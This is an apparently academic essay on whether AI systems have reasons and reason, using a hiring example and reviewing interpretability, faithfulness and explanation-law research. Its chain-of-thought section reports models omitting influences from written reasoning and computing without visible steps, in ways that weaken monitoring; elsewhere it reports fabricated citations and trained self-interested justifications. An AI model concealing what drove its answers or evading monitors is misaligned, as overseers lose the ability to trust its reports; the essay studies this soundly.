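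The distinction between standing and active attitudes is more useful here. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, but she actively judges that it is only some of the time. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would encode its standing beliefs and its activations would encode its active judgements. Swapping Texas for California changed the model's answer without changing its weights, which strengthens the doubt about Gottlieb and colleagues' argument from fixed weights.

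### Content, structure and taking

Kornblith counts a transition between representations as reasoning if it depends on what they are about. The Dallas and spider experiments provide about as strong evidence as any experiment could that a model's transitions meet this condition, since replacing one concept with another changed the answer to fit the new concept. They are also evidence that a model can treat Texas as settling which capital to name, in McHugh and Way's sense of "treat", because the way the model uses Texas would be appropriate only if Texas did settle this.

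Association is harder to rule out. Gottlieb and colleagues, who think that language models at most associate, could say that "Dallas" calls up "Texas", and that "Texas" and "capital" together call up "Austin". A chain of associations would also lead to "Sacramento" if someone replaced Texas with California. The experiments show an intermediate step, but an associative train of thought, such as a depressive's, can have intermediate steps too.

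Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require the step to result from a rule that applies to the structure of thoughts, whatever the thoughts are about. The swaps of France for China suggest that models have such rules, because different operations could all use the same replaced part. The probes that detect how a model connects names with countries also suggest this. Formal logic is probably the best place to look for these rules, because only structure matters there. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds four interlocking mechanisms for logic problems, including one that returns to the stated facts when a problem is hard. That looks more like a general procedure than the arithmetic heuristics, which are tied to particular ranges and kinds of number. A model may well have structured rules for some tasks and not for others.

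Other accounts require the states to belong to the thinker as a whole, not just to some part of it. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the state for "Spanish" affected what the model said about the passage and what it inferred from it, but not its ability to continue the passage fluently. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between what people can report and reason with and what they do automatically. States that are available for many tasks are more plausibly the model's own than a heuristic for numbers between 150 and 180 is. Whether availability is enough depends on what makes something a thinker, which the experiments cannot settle.

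Dretske's condition requires that training gave a state its effect because of what the state indicates, and experiments on a finished model do not reveal this. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at several stages of training and found that its final heuristics developed gradually. This fits Dretske's account but doesn't confirm it for any single neuron. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that most evidence on how models learn to reason in several steps without writing them out comes from small models trained on artificial tasks.

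None of these experiments shows that a model takes its premises to support its conclusion. To show that, researchers would have to find a state that represents this support, separate from the states that represent the premises and the conclusion. Suppressing that state should stop the model from drawing the conclusion even though the premises are still there. Activating it should make the model draw conclusions that its premises do not support.

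The nearest thing so far to a check on whether an answer is supported may be a mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, some of the model's features favour replying that it can't answer a question, and features for well-known people or things suppress them. By intervening on these features, the researchers could make the model act as if it knew things that it did not. The mechanism therefore controls whether the model answers, but it seems to respond to whether the subject is familiar rather than whether the answer is supported. In one case, the model apparently made up the title of a paper because it recognised the author's name.

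The links in a reason log would not show taking either. They record that one attitude played a substantial part in producing another, which is also true of the depressive's thoughts. One could add an entry in which the system judges that its premises support its conclusion, but this raises Carroll's question of why that judgement is not just another premise. And taking may not be a separate state, as Kietzmann's view implies, so failure to find one is weak evidence that a model never takes one thing to support another.

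### The objection from mere mechanism

Someone might accept all these results but say they only describe numbers causing other numbers. The state for Texas is a pattern of activations, and the model multiplies it by its weights to get another pattern. On this view, a successful explanation of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin rules out reasoning.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the same argument would rule out human reasoning. When Herbert concludes that April is well qualified, neurons in his brain cause other neurons to fire, and a complete description of this would not mention premises or conclusions. Most people do not infer that he failed to reason, because they accept that the same event can be explained at different levels. Someone who denies that a model reasons because it is "just" multiplying matrices must either deny that people reason or explain why the low-level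 description rules out reasoning in models but not in people. Williams and colleagues add that scientists who study mechanisms do not treat the lowest level as the most real. A biologist can explain what a cell does without following every molecule.

The lower-level explanation may also be less informative. "It multiplied matrices" is true of every answer a model gives, so it does not help anyone predict the next one. "It worked out that Dallas is in Texas" led to the correct prediction that the model would say "Sacramento" if researchers replaced Texas with California.

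The reply answers an objection, but it doesn't show that models reason. We had good grounds for thinking that people reason long before anyone looked at a brain, whereas it is in dispute whether we have such grounds for machines. Boghossian could also accept that brains are mechanisms and still ask what makes some of their processes inferences.

Some mechanisms do conflict with an explanation in terms of reasons. If Claude had reached "Austin" only through the direct connection from Dallas, it would not have worked out the state first. The objection can't be used to tell this case from the one the researchers found, because it applies equally to both routes, which consist entirely of multiplication.

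## What the reasons a model writes down can show

Herbert may not need experiments to find out a system's reasons, because some systems can state them. If a language model had ranked the applicants, he could ask it why April is not on the shortlist. It might reply that her file shows no experience managing a team.

This reply may be plausible, meaning that a sensible recruiter might turn someone down for that reason. It may name something that affected the ranking, so that the model would have ranked April higher if her file had mentioned a team. The model may also have been reasoning from her file to her rank as it wrote the reply. Each of these could be true without the others. A plausible reason may have had no influence on the ranking, and a sentence may influence a ranking even if the model did nothing that counts as reasoning.

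It also matters when the model writes its reason. An explanation that Herbert requests after the ranking can't affect it and can only report what did. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer and can help cause it. Users seldom see this text in full. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw chains of thought private. OpenAI did publish a summary of the chain of thought behind a famous mathematical proof, but two experts had rewritten it with the help of another model.

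### Plausible reasons

A plausible reason is weak evidence of what produced a decision. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues this about language models that explain human decisions. Suppose a company trains a model to predict Herbert's shortlists and give his reasons for them. If the predictions are accurate, the model has captured a pattern in his choices, but many different concerns could produce the same pattern. Sensible reasons show only that the model can write them. A good predictor combined with a separate program that invents a reason for each prediction would be just as accurate and sound just as sensible, even if the invented reasons mentioned nothing that influenced Herbert.

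Wang would accept that the model explains Herbert's decisions only if it passed a test that the storyteller would fail. The company would first have to say what the model is supposed to have identified, such as the information Herbert attends to. It could then hide the applicants' grades from Herbert and see whether his choices change as the explanation implies.

The argument also applies to a model's account of its own choices. The same network makes the choice and writes the reason, but it could write the reason using only the file and the choice it made, as an outsider could.

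Stated reasons also depend heavily on training and instructions. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 100 dilemmas. In half of them, the model played an administrator who discovers that an unqualified person was selected over a qualified one because of favouritism. The model had to either process the decision silently or leak the information to the victim.

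A Llama model at first justified 40% of its choices by citing rules or professional boundaries, and another 40% by citing moral principles such as fairness. After researchers trained it on norm-breaking examples, it appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, in 85% of its justifications. When they instructed the trained model to follow norms of honesty and fairness, it cited moral principles every time. The opposite instruction made the model appeal to self-interest 85% of the time even without the training. Each condition had only about 20 responses, and the training changed a second model, Qwen, less.

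Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether these reasons were faithful, meaning whether they described what produced the choices. They argue that a justification is useful to an auditor even if the model makes it up afterwards, because it reveals the model's priorities. The training also changed the models' actions. The stated reasons may have influenced the actions, or the training may have changed each separately. Either way, Herbert's employer could change the kind of reasons he reads by editing an instruction he never sees.

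### Supplying the missing fact

If a model says it rejected a candidate because her file lacks something, one can add what is missing and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with six small open models. The "candidates" were films and people in a question-answering dataset, so the results do not show how models treat job applicants, though the same method would work there.

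One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six candidates. It wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director died in 2010. The sentence was false, but the model's only stated reason for ruling out the film was that this information was missing. The model then chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence, although the question was not about that film.

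A model might also change its choice just because someone has altered a profile. Rastogi therefore tried giving the rejected rival's profile an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. Rastogi also added each of the two sentences to the profile of a third candidate that the model had not mentioned. When the profiles were left unchanged, the models repeated their original choices in all 1,264 cases.

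The table counts cases where only one of the two edits moved the choice to the edited candidate. In the first run, for example, 25 choices moved to the rejected rival only when its profile gained the missing fact, and 7 moved only when the profile gained the irrelevant sentence. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests.

| Edits compared | Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, six candidates |
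|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both in the rejected rival's profile | 25 to 7* | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both in the third candidate's profile | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5* |
| Missing fact in the rival's profile against the same fact in the third candidate's | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | 51 to 25* |
| Irrelevant sentence in the rival's profile against the same sentence in the third candidate's | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

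The 25 to 7 result is the best evidence that the stated reasons sometimes mattered, and it does not depend on any single model. But the same comparison was not significant in the other two runs, and in more than 90% of the first run's roughly 380 usable cases, the two sentences had the same effect on the choice.

A reason can still influence a model when supplying the missing fact doesn't change the model's choice. If April also lacks a licence that the job requires, adding team experience to her file may not get her shortlisted, even though lacking that experience counted against her. Rastogi therefore also measured the probability that a model would pick each candidate. In the first run, the missing fact raised the rejected rival's probability by 3.8 percentage points more than the irrelevant sentence did. The missing fact had the larger effect in all six such comparisons.

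The strongest result in the table, 36 to 9, came from adding an irrelevant sentence, which changed the model's choice more often when it was in the rejected rival's profile than when it was in the third candidate's. The rival is usually the model's second choice, so a small change to that profile may be enough to alter the outcome, though Rastogi could not confirm this. Anyone who added team experience to April's file without also testing an irrelevant sentence could mistake the effect of such a change for the effect of a reason.

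The experiment has other limits. The sentences with the missing fact read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and in the third of cases where the two were closest in naturalness, the first run's result was no longer significant. An added date could be relevant to the question itself, though the effects also appeared in other cases. The models never saw their earlier rejections, so each new choice was a separate decision. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

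In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. Herbert could catch this kind of mistake without an experiment, by reading April's file. But the mistake would not show that the model had misreported its reason, because a motivating reason can be false. If the model missed the line about her team, her supposed lack of experience may be what lowered her rank.

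### Steps written before the answer

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer, but it can also leave out other things that influenced it. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023, as did a team at Anthropic in 2025. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) summarises their findings as showing that biased prompts and hints can change a model's answers even when its written reasoning never mentions them. In Herbert's case, the model might rank April lower because of a stray remark in the prompt that the last manager disliked her, yet write only about her experience.

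By late 2026, whether such text counted as faithful depended a good deal on how researchers measured it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a chain of thought helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions, and whether it reveals that an added influence changed the answer. Training models to write less mostly made their text worse for prediction, but it still revealed biasing influences about as often as before. The first measure matters if Herbert wants to know how the model will treat the next applicant, and the second if he wants to find out whether April's name affected her rank.

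*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that, in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, the written steps can be uninformative even when the model cannot reach the answer without them. An older finding helps explain why. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, as Quanta Magazine recounts. The model apparently needed the extra computation that comes with producing more text, whatever the text was. In a 2025 study of open models, between 30% and 60% of the written steps had minimal causal impact on the answers to mathematics questions.

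*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. The method made the models' behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks. But a chain of thought can be informative about an output without giving the reason for it. For example, one that contained only "I will reject April" would predict her rejection perfectly.

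Models need written steps less than they used to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, to better reasoning without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute found the same trend in the tests behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in one of these tests GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong contest students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes. Comparing ten job applications is probably easier than the 40-minute problems, so such a model could decide April's rank before writing anything about her.

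### People who give false reasons

People also sincerely give reasons that cannot have been theirs. In the choice-blindness experiments, people chose between photos of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photo for another. Rastogi reports that at most 26% noticed the swap. The rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

A model's false account of a choice therefore does not show that it had no reasons or did not reason. The people in the experiments presumably liked something about the face they first chose, even though they later praised a different one.

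The parallel does not show that the model had reasons, or make a false explanation more useful. If the model writes that April lacks experience when her name lowered her rank, Herbert will check the wrong thing.

The choice-blindness experiments use a trick to show that people can be badly wrong about why they chose something, but they don't show that people usually are. Similarly, the experiments with hints show that models can omit an influence, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Someone extending Zerilli's argument for parity might still say that Herbert should trust a model's stated reasons as far as he trusts a colleague's, but neither set of experiments establishes this.

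Taking a model's word for its reasons is also harder to justify than taking a colleague's, because we can rerun the model's decisions. Rastogi had models repeat decisions thousands of times with one sentence of a file changed and no memory of the first occasion, which nobody can do with a colleague. A colleague may also feel bound by the reasons she has given, but a model that starts each choice afresh, as Rastogi's did, has no access to what it said about the last one.

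### Whether writing the steps is reasoning

Even if the written steps affect the answer, writing them may not be reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether the steps are valid, meaning that they form a sound line of reasoning, from whether they explain how the model got its answer. It treats validity as the better evidence of an ability to reason. But valid written steps are not enough to show that a system reasons, because a textbook also contains them and does not reason.

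Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that imitating human reasoning can itself be reasoning. They understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think this ability can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking out loud. It writes a step, builds the next step on it, and sometimes finds and corrects a mistake. Unlike a parrot, which gains no information from the words it repeats, a model can use its own text to reach answers it could not reach in one step. They accept that the model lacks understanding and common sense, which makes its reasoning brittle. But they point out that people also learn to reason partly by copying others, and often use shortcuts without grasping the principles behind them.

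But Block's giant table of conversations would behave in the same way. Each line it types depends on its own earlier lines, and it could print a worked solution that includes a mistake and a correction. If behaviour is enough for reasoning, the table reasons. Kempt and Lavie could reply that the intellectual capacity belongs to the programmers, not the table. But then whether a capacity is the machine's own depends on something about its inner process, and reasoning is no longer purely behavioural.

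Kempt and Lavie's view also gives little support to the claim that having reasons entails reasoning. A program that prints only a ranking does not imitate anyone thinking out loud, so it could treat April's inexperience as a reason, in the functional sense, without reasoning in their sense.

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define reasoning by its process instead. They restated the position in July 2026 as *What is AI reasoning?*. On their account, a reasoner has beliefs, evidence and a set of rules, and every new belief must result from applying one of the rules to what it already has:

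B_{t+1} = r(B_t, E_{t+1})

For Lawrence and Maasch, a reasoner reaches conclusions by applying a rule r from its current set to its beliefs at step t, B_t, and the evidence available at the next step, E_{t+1}. The system may learn its rules from data, or even pick among them at random, but it must apply each one exactly. A "reasoning zombie" sounds like a reasoner but doesn't reach its conclusions this way. Lawrence and Maasch believe that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist, but they do not try to settle whether current reasoning models are reasoners. They regard a chain of thought as neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation.

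Almost any function can count as a rule, so the definition's requirement that rules be applied exactly excludes very little until someone specifies the rule. A program that looks up April's score in a table is exactly applying the rule of finding her row and printing the number there. A neural network exactly applies the function that its weights define. Lawrence and Maasch ask researchers to identify the rules in each case.

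The same model can count as reasoning with respect to one rule but not another. The models that subtract using many small heuristics are usually right, but they do not apply the rule for subtraction exactly, so with respect to subtraction they are zombies. It is less clear why following a rule approximately should never count as reasoning. A person who carries a digit wrongly is still doing arithmetic, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for such errors when they say that a mind contains a rule.

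Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, denies that language models reason. A model takes the text so far, x, and assigns a probability κ(y | x) to each possible continuation y. If y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens, a logical system should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is close to zero. It should also give nearly the same probabilities when someone rewords x without changing its logic. Training does not enforce either condition. It only makes the model match patterns in its data, so the model is logical to the extent that those patterns happen to make it so. Højer concludes that we should not call this reasoning, which dictionaries and researchers define as logical and systematic thinking. "Inference" would be a better word, but Højer means by it what statisticians mean, which is close to prediction. Boghossian's inference is something quite different.

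Højer's conditions are useful measures of how logical a model is, but they are a poor test of whether it reasons at all. People's choices also change when someone rewords a question, and nobody concludes that people never reason. Describing a model in terms of probabilities doesn't settle whether it reasons, any more than describing a brain in terms of neurons does. Much of the evidence is also out of date. Højer cites models from 2024 and 2025 that failed simple tasks, but in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

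That success does not show how the model did it. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI believes the company's model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks such models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the written steps to the words people mumble to jog their memory, which can help even if they mean very little. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task.

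The article also cites a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he ought to prove. McDermott says the programmer should call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Baum and colleagues avoid this mistake as long as they use "treating as a reason" only in the sense their functional definition allows, but someone who reads "my reason was" in a model's output has no such definition to consult.

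### A written "therefore"

None of these definitions includes Boghossian's taking condition, which requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. People often express this taking with "so" or "therefore", and models often write these words too. Suppose a model writes, "The job requires five years of experience. April has two. Therefore", and goes on to reject her. If it recommends her when researchers replace "Therefore" with "Nevertheless", the word affects its answer.

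This would be better evidence than a reason the model gave later. Boghossian objects that a later answer cannot make something a person's reason, but here the word comes before the conclusion and helps to produce it. Still, the result would not show that the model took one claim to support another. A system that had learned only that different text usually follows "therefore" and "nevertheless" would pass the same test.

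A better experiment would also vary the premises. Researchers could write "April speaks Spanish. Therefore" and see whether the model still rejects her. If it rejected her just as readily, "therefore" would be a cue for rejection. If it rejected her only when the premises counted against her, it would also be responding to what the premises support. That would be good evidence that the model treats them as support in McHugh and Way's sense, which does not require it to represent them as support.

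Even in that case, the written word could not itself be the taking. Once the model has written "therefore", the word is more text for it to process, much like an extra premise, and something still has to get the model from that text to the conclusion. This is Carroll's regress again. The word can express a taking or perhaps help to cause one, but it isn't the taking, and the same is true when a person says it aloud. Children also learn the word from others, so we can't dismiss the model's "therefore" as an imitation merely because the model learned it from human writing. It is an imitation only if nothing in the model has the role that taking has in a person.

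*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the reasoning in a solution was valid. The probe picked up information about validity. But when a solution reached the right answer by invalid steps, the model's internal state tended to shift towards matching the correctness of the answer as the model worked through the solution. These models were assessing solutions rather than drawing their own conclusions, and a probe cannot show that a state controls anything. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about identifying taking by its internal signature, because a state that seems to track whether the premises support the conclusion may partly track whether the conclusion is right. A thinker can be sure that a conclusion is right without seeing any support for it in the premises.

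## What people do with reason explanations, and what each use requires

Herbert has to approve a shortlist whether or not anyone finds a state in the hiring system that counts as taking one thing to support another. He may want the system's reasons so he can catch a fault, predict its next recommendation, or work out whether he or the system is wrong about April. He may also have to answer for the decision later, and April may want the reasons so she can object to it. An explanation that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

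### Finding a fault and predicting the next output

Finding a fault requires the least. If Herbert is told that the system ranked April low because she has one year of experience, and her CV lists ten, he knows that something has gone wrong. He knows this whether or not anything in the system took one year of experience to count against her.

For this purpose, the notion of a reason may even be too narrow. The reason is enough to make Herbert suspicious, but the engineer who has to repair the program also needs to know the other causes, such as the stray character that makes it read ten as one, which is not a reason on any sensible account.

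Prediction requires only that the outputs follow the stated pattern. If Herbert hears that experience counts for more than grades, he can guess how the system will rank the next applicant, even if the system looks up every score in a table. Reason explanations may not be the best kind for prediction, though. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people predicted a system's behaviour better after counterfactual explanations than after explanations of what caused the output. But the systems in those experiments were very simple, such as one that judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit.

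### Answering for a decision

Baum and colleagues want reason explanations mainly for the sake of moral responsibility, meaning that someone can fittingly be praised or blamed. Suppose a fully automatic system rejects April because she is a Black woman. There may be nobody to blame. Many people built, accredited and bought the system, but perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output, and it may even be the least biased system that anyone could have made.

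They think this is bad because people who may have to take the blame have an incentive to be careful, and because April has an interest in someone admitting the wrong and making amends. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. It seems that April should have somebody to blame, since so many people contributed to the system that harmed her.

They propose letting a person make the final decision, but argue this is not enough. A person is directly responsible for an action, under a given description, only if she is in a position to know that she is doing it. For example, a woman who flips a light switch and electrocutes her neighbour through an unforeseeable fault is responsible for turning on the light, but not for electrocuting anyone. Similarly, if Herbert has good grounds to trust an accredited system and follows its biased recommendation, he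 knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

Herbert's position is worse when he disagrees with the system and is unsure of his own judgement. He then can't tell which choice would get the company the better manager. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know which candidate to choose. Baum and colleagues conclude that without an explanation, the recommendation is either pointless, because he would have made the same choice anyway, or an obstacle to his deciding responsibly.

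This overstates the case a little, because if the system is a good independent judge, its agreement gives Herbert grounds for more confidence. When they disagree, he could go with whichever of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but they point out that the two records may be equally good, and that it is hard to tell whether past hires were the best applicants.

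A more serious doubt is whether Herbert's ignorance fully excuses him. In the case of disagreement, he knows that such programs can have hidden biases. If he follows the recommendation anyway, we might blame him for taking a risk with April's interests, though not for knowingly discriminating against her. So the missing explanation may change what he is responsible for without relieving him of all responsibility. He would still need the explanation to avoid wronging her.

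The argument does require the explanation to be accurate. Suppose the system marked applicants down for a combination of college, hobbies and zip code. If Herbert learns this, he may notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and suspect discrimination. If he is told instead that the reason was work experience, he still won't know why the system marked him down, but he will probably be more confident that he does.

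No step of the argument requires the system to reason. Herbert needs to know what information affected the recommendation and how. If the system also took that information to support its recommendation, that would not help him avoid discriminating against April. But blaming the *system* would presumably require it to control its conclusions in something like the way Boghossian thinks people do.

### Two kinds of disagreement

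Baum and colleagues divide disagreements between Herbert and the system into two kinds. In a disagreement of fact, they have different information or different levels of confidence in it. In a disagreement of relation, they accept the same facts but treat them differently. They may disagree about whether a fact counts for or against April, how much it counts, or whether it strengthens, weakens or cancels another consideration.

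Herbert can often settle a disagreement of fact by checking April's CV. For a disagreement of relation, he needs to know the role and weight of each important piece of information, so it is not enough to hear that April would have made the shortlist if her mother had not bribed Yale.

But the roles and weights only show Herbert where he and the system disagree. Suppose he learns that the system counts April's combination of strengths against her because applicants like her soon leave. If a colleague had said this, he could ask the colleague to defend it. A ranking program cannot defend its weights, and the fact that it uses a weight is not an argument for that weight. Herbert has to check the claim another way, for example by finding out how many such applicants left and how soon.

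That works because the disagreement is partly about something he can look up. It doesn't work if he and the system differ over whether honesty matters more than useful connections. The weight the system gives honesty is then no evidence of who is right, unless he has some reason to trust the values of the people whose decisions it learned from. The functional sense is enough to find such a disagreement but not to resolve it, and evidence that the system reasons wouldn't resolve it either.

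### What the law asks lenders to say

April may want to contest the decision herself. Credit law has dealt with this problem longer than hiring law has, and it uses the word "reasons" much as Baum and colleagues do.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant a statement of reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) repeats that these reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The Bureau publishes sample forms with a checklist of reasons. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), the circular bars lenders from simply relying on the checklist if its reasons are not the real ones, even when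 a complex model made the assessment.

The guidance has since lost much of its standing. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), and its website now marks the 2023 circular as archived. The law firm Steptoe notes in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* that many of the documents withdrawn that month interpreted the Act or Regulation B. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal a statute, but they have less official help in applying that requirement to a model that nobody fully understands.

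The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because an automated assessment found the person's credit inadequate. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula is not enough, but the Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be.

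Neither rule requires anything in the model to have counted a low income against the applicant. The American rule concerns factors that affected a score, and the European rule concerns a procedure applied to data. This shows that the functional usage is workable, but not that models have motivating reasons, since the American statement gives the *lender's* reasons for refusing. The Court suggests a counterfactual explanation, which is also less demanding than Baum and colleagues would like.

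Giving reasons in law also serves purposes that an accurate list of factors can't. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four: to improve the decision, to let people challenge it, to respect the people involved as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Much of this depends on how giving reasons affects a human decision-maker. A judge thinks more carefully when she knows she will have to write an opinion, but generating an explanation after a program has decided doesn't change its decision. They conclude that explanations for the users of AI serve only the last purpose well, which is dangerous if the explanations are unreliable.

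Their argument is strongest against fully automatic decisions. If Herbert has to give April his own reasons for rejecting her, that may still make him more careful. Their argument also understates how much explanations can help people challenge decisions. If the system read April's ten years of experience as one year, she could use an accurate statement of that error to challenge her rejection.

### Whether talk of reasons misleads people

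Graff doubts that machines have motivating reasons at all and worries that describing them as if they did creates false expectations and possibly over-reliance. Experiments can test whether such descriptions have these two effects, since both concern what people do.

People find it natural to explain machines by their purposes. Gyevnar and colleagues showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. Even when asked only to describe the car's actions, participants used phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "in order to", in 38% of their descriptions. The researchers told half of the participants that the car was self-driving, and this half mentioned goals and intentions in their explanations about as much as the other half did.

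Another 382 people then rated the explanations. They slightly preferred those written in answer to a question about what goal the car's action served over those describing how things might have gone differently. Explanations of what had influenced the car did as well as those written about its goal. This gives some support to Baum and colleagues' preference for reasons over counterfactuals, but not to a preference for reasons over the causal explanations that Graff recommends. Whichever question an explanation answered, people rated it higher if they thought it mentioned the car's goals or intentions.

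These ratings don't show that anyone was misled. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that people may talk as if machines had mental states for convenience, without believing it. The ratings also don't show that the explanations were accurate, because onlookers wrote them from the animations and knew nothing about how any car's software worked.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, come closer to isolating the effect of words. They gave 718 people in the United States several pages about language models or recommendation systems. For each technology, one version used human terms, such as saying that models "think", and the other described mechanisms. The wording made no substantial difference to people's views on questions such as whether AI itself is responsible for harms or whether humans might lose control of it. Reading warnings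 about the dangers of AI did change the views of another 97 people, so the experiment could detect a shift. This counts against the idea that a few human terms quickly distort people's opinions of AI. But the texts described AI in general, and nobody had to decide whether to follow a recommendation.

Other experiments measured such decisions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people to judge a model's answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, with either no explanation or one of four kinds of explanation.

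| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures only partly support this. Both raised acceptance of right answers considerably, but chains of thought barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised it by about four points, which is only about four judgements with 25 people in each group. The lower figure for two-sided arguments is more encouraging but rests on equally few people.

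The same experiment gives better evidence of false expectations. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model wrote the argument after the AI had reached its answer.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations in ordinary language made people's decisions more accurate, but mainly because people followed the advice more often, which improves results when the advice is usually right. They did not get better at spotting bad advice. People also followed the advice more when they could see that the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, although agreement did not make the advice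 more likely to be right. Herbert might likewise find a recommendation more convincing because it comes with several reasons that all support it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an explanation's wording. To test Graff's claim about over-reliance, researchers would have to give two groups the same accurate information about the same outputs. One group would read that the system's *reason* for leaving April out was her short work history, and the other would read that the entry for work history *lowered her score*. If the first group followed bad recommendations more often, the wording would be the cause. There is fair evidence that explanations can persuade people without helping them detect errors, but no direct evidence that calling them reasons makes this worse.

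### Trusting the system in new situations

Graff's worry is most plausible when people use a reason to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar circumstances. Explaining something by its goal is attractive partly because goals tend to stay the same when circumstances change. As Gyevnar and colleagues point out, someone who means to drive home will take another route if the usual road is closed. If Herbert hears that the system prefers April's rivals because they have more experience, he may assume that it will keep looking for experience in any form.

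The functional sense does not justify this assumption. The entry for experience may have affected April's rank because of a pattern that holds only for applicants like those in the training data. If the company starts hiring for a new kind of job, the same entry might have no effect, or the opposite one. Herbert can rely on the reason only if the information keeps its role when other things change. That requires more than having affected one output, but a system could meet this requirement without satisfying Boghossian's taking condition.

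People seem to give an adviser's reasons less weight when more depends on its future behaviour. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice on everyday dilemmas from three chatbots. The first recommended what the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. The second appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite choice. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons. People chose to ask the second for advice in 40% of cases, more often than either of the others. This preference weakened when they chose an adviser for new tasks. They refused all three in 12% of cases if the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% if it would act for them.

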